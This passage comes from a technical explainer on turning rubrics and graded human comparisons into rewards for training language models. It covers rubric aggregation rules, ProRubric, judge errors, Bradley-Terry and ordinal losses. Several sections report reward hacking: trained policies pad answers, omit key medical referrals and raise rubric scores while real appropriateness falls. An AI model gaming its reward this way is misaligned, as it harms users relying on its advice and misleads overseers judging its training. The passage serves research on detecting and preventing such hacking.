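| Lists common side effects | +2 | Yes |
| States a maximum dose above the leaflet's | −10 | Yes |

The answer scores (7 − 10)/20 = −0.15, below the 0 that a blank reply would get. HealthBench clips only the average score over all conversations to between 0 and 1. If a developer instead clips the reward for each answer, the dangerous answer and the blank one both get 0, so training no longer favors the blank one.

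*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that prevents negative scores by giving points for every fault the answer avoids. The painkiller answer then gets 7/30, or 0.23, and a blank reply gets 10/30, or 0.33. The points given to a blank reply make no difference under GRPO, because for any one prompt the formula only shifts and rescales the HealthBench scores, and GRPO cancels both changes when it computes advantages.

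### From a benchmark to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a policy. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so every weight was above zero.

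They compared two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. Explicit aggregation takes the weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts, and implicit aggregation uses a single grade from 1 to 10 for the whole rubric. These resemble the item and overall methods that Dev and colleagues compared for grading.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others scored 23.9% when the reward was a 1–10 grade with no rubric, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge saw a rubric written from that reference. Implicit aggregation did best overall across the experiments. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, and less from adding up yes-or-no verdicts.

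The importance labels and pitfalls made little difference. The score was 37.2% with all criteria and labels, the same without the pitfalls, and 38.8% without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls in advance may not anticipate the errors the policy actually makes.

One of their rubrics shows the weakness of a weighted average. The rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and recommending the safe dose is one of its seven criteria. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria still gets 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 0.81.

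### When minor points make up for a missed referral

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is an urgent hospital referral. An answer that misses only the referral scores 0.9, while one that includes it but misses four minor criteria scores 0.6. If both are in the same GRPO group, training favours the answer without the referral.

A gate withholds the reward unless the answer meets a named criterion. With a gate on the referral, the first answer scores 0 and the second still scores 0.6. (Some developers do something similar with whole qualities, by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score.)

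A larger weight can also reverse the order. If the referral has weight $w$ and the other nine criteria have weight 1, the first answer gets $9/(9+w)$ and the second gets $(w+5)/(9+w)$, so the second scores higher once $w$ is above 4. To guarantee that no combination of minor points outweighs the referral, $w$ must be above 9, more than half the total. This is manageable for one critical criterion but awkward for three, because each can then compensate for another.

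### The ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether policies learn to exploit compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba, using GRPO and rubrics with about 30 criteria for each medical prompt. ByteDance's Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the finished policies on two measures.

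Coverage is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that HealthBench's physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of surrounding it with other details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on these criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

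After training on the weighted sum, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked. The model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

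The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, the reward is

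$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

This rule changes which improvements are worth making. If a group has five equal criteria and the policy meets each independently with probability $p$, a small increase in the chance of meeting one criterion adds $5p^4$ times as much to the expected reward as it would under a sum, where the gain doesn't depend on $p$. That is 0.31 times as much when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.3 times as much when $p$ is 0.9, so completing a nearly finished group becomes more valuable than meeting scattered criteria.

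In one example, ProRubric grouped 32 criteria for an answer about a car accident victim into four, with 59 points for recognising an emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. Because the group scores are added together, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. ProRubric therefore limits how much points in one group can make up for points lost in another, but doesn't prevent it.

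The table shows the medical results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups, all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
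| One grade for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training with ProRubric beat training on the weighted sum on both measures, but it still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. The pattern was the same for the 8B model, whose appropriateness was about 62 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

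Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Four levels of credit per group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Here, whether criteria earned points one by one mattered much more than whether the score was binary or graded.

Shorter answers were no more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the loss. Changing the weights did not help either, though this was a mild test. If all the criteria started with equal weights, tripling the weights of the critical ones would have raised their share of the points from 13.5% to about 38%, so an answer could still offset failures on critical criteria with points from the others.

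A KL penalty restored the appropriateness of the policy trained on the sum only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, where a coefficient of 0.01 gave coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 4B model on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score. This raised its appropriateness well above the untrained model's, to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Filtering by a rubric score can therefore work well even when reinforcement learning on a similar score does harm. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model copied existing answers instead of learning from its own. The fine-tuned model also got worse at exam questions in medicine and science.

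### Missing criteria or bad addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal earlier in 2026. After they trained a model on medical rubrics, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, and judges who did not see it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. In their data, 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could mislead.

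*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage to adding up the criteria, because regrouping the same criteria reduced it. But another of its experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as from regrouping, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The new criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain was to be expected. Still, missing criteria and unlimited compensation both seem to matter, and they have to be fixed separately.

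It is less clear whether ProRubric improved the model. Comparing answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric-trained model's in about two thirds of the pairs where its choice was consistent, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

The effect of the sum also depends on the task. On a set of four general criteria, it lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the sum did slightly better than ProRubric. Compensation is less of a problem when the user wants extra material.

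### Testing a reward by editing answers

Some of this was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
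| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, deleting the key recommendation changed the score no more than rewording the answer, which alters nothing important, while mentioning an extra item added seven points. A policy could therefore raise its score by dropping the advice and mentioning an extra item. ProRubric also penalises deleting the advice only slightly, which is consistent with its incomplete recovery.

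Editing an answer can test the judge as well as the aggregation rule. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and removed everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. No aggregation rule can correct these errors, so Fan and Yoon change how the judge scores each criterion. It separately scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three, so a high mark on one cannot offset a low mark on another.

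### Softer gates and dependencies

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones and score many of them 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer gets zero reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. It can therefore partly meet one essential criterion and still pass. Additional criteria count only if the answer passes.

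The gate is stricter than it sounds because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores within a group of answers to magnify small differences. If every answer in a group scores between 0.91 and 0.99, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Any answer below the group's best on an essential criterion then counts as partly meeting it at most, and falling short on two essential criteria reduces the reward to zero.

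On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the method averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for a reward based on the final answer alone. This is modest evidence for the method as a whole but weak evidence for the gate, because the two set-ups also differed in their criteria and judging.

Some criteria only make sense if another one holds. An answer should not earn much for citing evidence if the facts it cites are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric, then reduce a criterion's credit when its conditions are in doubt. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, its adjusted score is

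$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{j}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on and $\lambda_j$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion does not apply at all without $j$. Suppose the use of evidence scores 0.9 and the accuracy of the facts, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.3. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 0.40. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a hard gate would use 0.

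Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and averaged their scores over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with a hard gate and 72.6 with the soft adjustment. The graph itself mattered, because training with randomly rewired dependencies gave slightly worse results than the sum on the medical benchmark.

The hard gate probably performed worse than the soft adjustment because it discarded too much credit. When people had judged that the condition held, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit due, compared with 65% for the soft adjustment. This is good evidence against using hard gates on many criteria with an unreliable judge, but a single gate on an easily checked criterion may do better. The benchmarks also score answers against rubrics, so these results do not show whether the soft adjustment prevents the kind of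 damage that appeared only on held-out criteria in the ProRubric experiments.

Whole-rubric scoring needs neither groups nor a graph, and it matched ProRubric in medicine. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. It also leaves the judge to weigh the criteria against each other, so a developer who sees a 6 out of 10 cannot tell how much a missed referral lowered the score.

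### Equal weights with unequal effects

Criteria with equal weights can still affect the reward unequally. A judge can give each criterion a continuous score based on how much more probability it assigns to "yes" than to "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when answers meet it and when they do not. If two equally weighted criteria have gains of 20 and 5, meeting the first raises the reward four times as much, on average, as meeting the second.

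Correcting each score by dividing it by its gain made the rewards worse at ranking answers. Using Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues measured how often the rewards ordered a whole group of answers correctly by the number of criteria each one really met. Dividing by the gains lowered this from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to calculate them. When a gain is small, dividing by it also magnifies the judge's random errors.

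Their alternative limits extreme scores. It sorts the scores in a group of answers, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds each cluster's median. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that one, so one very confident verdict cannot outweigh several moderate ones. This method put 77.2% of groups in the right order.

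Yes-or-no verdicts scored 31.4%, largely because they produced many ties. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, they scored 62.8%, compared with 85.4% for the clipped scores. Continuous scores are therefore better for ranking answers by the number of criteria they meet, although here they measure the judge's confidence, not partial success. Training with clipped scores raised a model's result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with unclipped scores raised it to 45.8. Meeting one criterion can still make up for failing another, because the ranking that Fan and colleagues treat as correct counts every criterion equally.

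### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules also produce more tied groups, from which GRPO learns nothing. Suppose a policy meets each of ten equally weighted criteria independently with the same probability. The table shows how often all eight answers in a group would then get the same reward.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Sum of ten criteria | Two groups of five | One group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
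| 80% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 40% |
| 50% | Under 0.1% | 60% | 99% |

Putting the criteria into two groups of five wastes almost no data for the stronger policy, but more than half for the weaker one. In the ProRubric experiments, putting all the criteria in one group gave every answer the same reward in 63% to 66% of groups of answers. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with ProRubric, while appropriateness was the same. Whether a sparser signal is worthwhile depends on how often the policy succeeds, which is a question for the theory of partial credit.

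Judging errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer will fail a group of ten criteria 26% of the time. Judges also often give undeserved credit. In 36% of the 53,447 such cases that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge that gives one verdict on a whole group may make the same mistake. It is safer to have the judge check each criterion separately and have a program check that all of them are met.

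### Deciding which criteria may compensate

A developer can start by showing experts a pair of answers for each important criterion, one that misses only that criterion and one that meets it but misses several minor ones. If the experts prefer the second answer however many minor criteria it misses, the important criterion needs a gate. If they switch to the first answer once the second misses four or five minor criteria, a larger weight is enough. Criteria that are useless without one another belong in a group, and those that lose value when another fails can have a soft dependency. The rest can go into an ordinary sum.

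A rubric should have few gates, and the judge should be reliable on each of them. If the judge often misses an urgent referral that is in the answer, the developer should reword that criterion before making it a gate. If the policy almost never passes a gate, the developer can start by giving the criterion a heavy weight, then make it a gate once some answers in most groups pass.

The next step is to edit a few hundred answers from the untrained model. Deleting the critical advice should lower the reward clearly more than rewording it does, and adding irrelevant terms should not raise the reward. The developer can then adjust the rule before training begins.

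During training, the developer needs criteria that are not part of the reward. Ideally, different experts write these criteria and focus on the user's main decision instead of repeating the checklist. A judge from another model family should apply them to new prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable routine: every 20 steps, a stronger judge and the training judge both grade the policy's answers. A growing gap between their scores suggests reward hacking. The routine also tracks the training reward, so that a fix that only slows learning is not mistaken for a success.

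These checks have to start early, because in repeat runs of the ProRubric experiments, the policy trained on the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on appropriateness in the first 50 of 300 steps. Every comparison should include the untrained model, since a new aggregation rule can beat the old one and still leave the policy worse than it was before training. Developers should also keep some held-out criteria unused until the final test, because if they pick the best of a dozen rules by their held-out scores, they are fitting the reward to those criteria too.

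## Training a reward model on graded comparisons

A rubric requires someone to write down in advance what a good answer contains. Raters can instead compare two answers, and they can often tell how much better one is. Developers use such comparisons to train reward models, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. Standard training uses only which answer won, not by how much.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

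The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the usual way to fit it, which is to look for the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single judgements. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise. For one pair, with $\Delta$ as the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss is

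$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

The steepness of this loss, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, determines how hard training pushes the two rewards apart. It is 0.5 when the gap $\Delta$ is zero and 0.27 when the gap is 1, and it never reaches zero. Training on a single comparison therefore always pushes the gap wider, and only conflicting comparisons stop it from growing. If 73% of raters prefer the first answer, the gap settles at 1, because $\sigma(1)=0.73$, so the model's estimate of how much better an answer is depends on how often that answer wins.

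Suppose a rater judges a corrected version of the painkiller answer "much better" than the original, which gives the dangerous maximum dose, and "slightly better" than a copy of the corrected version with a spelling mistake. If both verdicts are recorded only as wins, the data no longer shows which preference was stronger. Asking more people does not help, since nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version both times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar example and add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so a win rate could not be estimated anyway. Recording only wins is even worse for a verdict of "about equal", which the developer has to drop or turn into a win for one side.

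Reducing grades to wins and losses is still the most common practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Margins, scales and soft labels

Developers have tried three simple changes to the loss. Meta's margin loss, from *Llama 2* (2023), subtracts a number $m$ from the gap, so that the winner has to lead by more when the preference is strong. Nvidia's scaled loss multiplies the whole loss by $m$, which is like showing the model the same pair $m$ times. A soft label treats the grade as a probability $p$ that the preferred answer really is better:

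$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta),$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The table shows what each loss does when the current gap is 1. The margin or scale is 3 for the strongest preference and 1 for "slightly better", and the soft labels are 0.95 and 0.75 respectively.

| Loss | Loss, strongest preference | Push, strongest preference | Push, "slightly better" | Gap at which the push stops |
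|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Never |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 | Never |
| Soft label | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.9 and 1.1 |

The size of the loss is not very informative by itself. The soft label's 0.36 is close to the plain 0.31, but only the soft label, of the four, gives each grade its own target gap. The scaled loss counts one strong vote for more than two weak ones. If one rater finds answer A much better than B and two raters find B slightly better, the plain loss puts B ahead by 0.69, while the scaled loss puts A ahead by 0.41. That is desirable if the strong vote came from the only rater who noticed the wrong dose.

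The gains have been small. On Meta's test set, a margin of up to 3 raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and slightly lowered it on near-ties, from 54.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%, and a margin a third as large did about as well. The margin also split the reward scores into a high cluster and a low one, which *Llama 2* describes as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. This split is a drawback for rewarding partly correct answers, which should score in the middle. Meta dropped the margin from its next reward model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin alone added little on strong preferences, because those answers were already far apart, but that it worked well with soft labels.

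Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) give the best comparison of these losses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had three to five people judge which answer in each pair was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 7,000 pairs. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. The scaled loss did better than the plain loss on safety and hard chat questions, but worse on reasoning.

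The same people had also rated each answer's helpfulness separately, from 0 to 4. A model trained to predict those ratings scored 93.0%, so the choice between ratings and comparisons hardly mattered once both kept the grade. The ratings model has a practical advantage because its scores can be interpreted on their own. A 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can use it as a cut-off when filtering training data. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which are only useful for comparing answers to the same prompt.

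The choice of loss made no clear difference when the researchers trained policies on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Policies trained with DPO versions of the three losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, with margins of error of about 3 points. Nvidia kept the scaled loss for the Bradley-Terry reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

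### Learning where the grades begin

Someone has to choose the margins, scales and soft labels by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the equivalent numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward gap $\Delta = r(y_1)-r(y_2)$ can be positive or negative, and a series of thresholds divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. A grade whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$ has probability

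$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta).$$

With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, for example, a gap of 1 gives these probabilities:

| Grade of $y_1$ | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −3 | 1.8% |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
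| Much better | Above 3 | 11.9% |

A tie is the middle interval, so "about equal" becomes an ordinary grade. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater chose. For "much better" this is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-3)$, which is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the model learns the value 3. The two losses differ for the middle grades. If a rater says "slightly better" and the reward model predicts a gap of 5, the margin loss is nearly zero, while the ordinal loss is about 4.0 because the gap is far too large for that grade.

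Afsharrad and colleagues also try an all-threshold loss, which adds up a penalty for every threshold. The penalty is small if the gap is on the correct side of the threshold and grows with the distance if it is on the wrong side. With the thresholds above, the total penalty for a "much better" pair is 3.9 at a gap of 1 and 9.9 at a gap of −1, which is on the wrong side of more thresholds.

Both losses need regularization, a penalty that keeps the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit. If every pair already falls in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by 10 leaves the predicted grades the same but gives them higher probabilities. For example, when two rewards differ by 1 and the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5, the predicted grade has a probability of 24.5%. When the difference is 10 and the thresholds are 5 and 15, the probability is 98.7%. The loss therefore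 keeps falling as the numbers grow, and no finite solution is best. Adding a multiple of the squared thresholds to the loss prevents this. It limits the rewards too, since the differences between them have to fit between the thresholds.

The researchers trained reward models from three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two Nvidia datasets, then tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows the average of the six results on each benchmark and how often ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, their best version, beat each alternative.

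| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Ordinal regression did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 9 of 12 times, with one tie |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 9 of 12 times |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 11 of 12 times |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 9 of 12 times |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% | |

This is moderate evidence for learned thresholds. Each result comes from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests that runs vary a good deal. Randomly moving every label up or down one level hardly changed the RewardBench average (84.6% against 84.3%) but raised the reasoning score from 80.4% to 88.1%, an improvement that damaged labels should not cause. The experiment also shows that these benchmarks barely depend on the exact grade, because they only measure which answer scores higher.

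Predicting the grade itself is a more direct test. On held-out HelpSteer3 data, the model chose the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On HelpSteer2, those figures were 30% and 72.5%. Based on the grade distribution in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, always guessing "about equal" would come within one level on roughly 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so the model had learned to predict grades, but less well than the 85% suggests. Fitting thresholds to already trained margin, scaled or soft-label models put at most 49% of predictions within one level, which is worse than always guessing "about equal".

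Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, its average error was 87% smaller than with the plain loss. Much of this reduction may be due to the scale of the rewards. The penalty on the thresholds keeps all the rewards small, so the errors would shrink even if the model were no better calibrated.

### Grades as estimates of a vote

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give soft labels a theoretical basis. They convert each grade to a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and assume that, averaged over raters, it equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer:

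$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x,y_1,y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which the average of 787 people's guesses at the weight of an ox was off by one pound. To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

If the assumption holds, finer grades have the same mean as yes-or-no labels but less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option worth 0.5, raters could choose 1 with probability 0.6 and the tie with probability 0.4, which keeps the mean at 0.8 and lowers the variance to 0.06. With five evenly spaced grades, the variance can fall to 0.01. The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so the expected loss is the same in all three cases. Liu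 and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee that the reward model will work on new data, though the theorem does not quantify the improvement.

They tested this with simulated labels. They treated a large reward model's preference shares as the true ones and drew labels from them to train two small models. With yes-or-no, three-level and five-level labels, the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7%, 80.2% and 81.0%, and the Gemma model's was 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. Because the researchers drew the labels to satisfy their assumption, the experiment supports the theory's prediction but cannot show that human raters behave as assumed.

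There is reason to doubt that they do. Nearly everyone would prefer the painkiller answer without the spelling mistake, so under the proposed guideline its advantage is close to 100% and the rater should give it the top grade. But a rater who uses "slightly better" in the ordinary sense means that the improvement is small. The guideline asks raters to grade how many people would prefer an answer, while a developer comparing partly correct answers usually wants to know how much better one is than the other.

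In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of pairs at 32,768 and changed the share of ties.

| Share of ties | RewardBench, Llama | RewardBench, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

A model trained only on ties can minimise the loss by giving every answer the same reward, and both models did so. Replacing up to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties made little difference to ranking, but it made the predicted preference shares far more realistic. The Gemma model's loss against the true shares fell from 6.5 without ties to 0.6 with 25% ties, because the model trained without ties was very overconfident.

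Rao and Kupper's older model adds ties to Bradley-Terry with a parameter that sets how common they are. Liu and colleagues object that this parameter needs tuning and that a model with five grades would need several. Ordinal regression is the same as Rao and Kupper's model when there are three grades, and it answers the objection by learning the thresholds during training.

### Is the right order enough?

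Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that none of this precision is necessary. They say that if a reward model puts answers in the right order, changing its scores without changing that order will not affect the result of optimisation, so an ordinary binary classifier should be enough. They label every answer that won its comparison 1 and every answer that lost 0, train a classifier on individual answers, and use its score as the reward.

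In more than 12,000 runs, with another reward model supplying the labels, the classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry models. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that a simple method can handle noisy labels better, but the researchers tested each reward model only by having it pick the best of 500 answers. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not have shown any harm from wrong gaps between them. The researchers chose this test partly because reinforcement learning for every run would have taken too much computation.

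Reinforcement learning does depend on the gaps. Take the earlier example of a starting model that gives a fully right answer 10% of the time, a half-right one 60% and a wrong one 30%, with a KL coefficient of 0.5. The right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0. Three reward models that agree on the order but not on the half-right answer lead to very different best policies:

| Reward for the half-right answer | Right | Half-right | Wrong |
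|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 78% | 6% |

GRPO is just as sensitive. In a group with one answer of each kind, training reinforces a half-right answer if its reward is 0.9, which is above the group's mean, and discourages it if its reward is 0.1, which is below the mean. All three reward models would pick the same best answer out of 500.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one,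 and experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo a uniform shrinking of the gaps between scores, but it also magnifies any noise in those gaps and does not correct uneven spacing.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) provides direct evidence that reshaping rewards changes the outcome even when their order stays the same. Its method first subtracts a reference reward for each prompt, then applies a function that levels off for high scores. Neither step improved alignment alone, so the method needs both. The reference is necessary because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so a score of 2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another.

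Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model a developer would prefer, because the data don't show how to trade one prompt off against another. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another improves the style on two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected about 25,000 such judgements, which took an estimated 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. A reward model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained on wins, though some of that advantage was expected because only the first was trained on amounts.

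A developer who collects graded comparisons should check that the training algorithm uses the grades. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of two answers, a $100 gap counts the same as a 20-cent gap.

### Disagreement and ties

A rater's grade is one way to set a margin. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use disagreement instead. For each pair they drew ten judgements from a Llama model and set the margin to

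$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5},$$

where $k$ is the number of judgements in favour of the first answer. A unanimous verdict gives a margin of 1, nine to one gives 0.8 and an even split gives 0.

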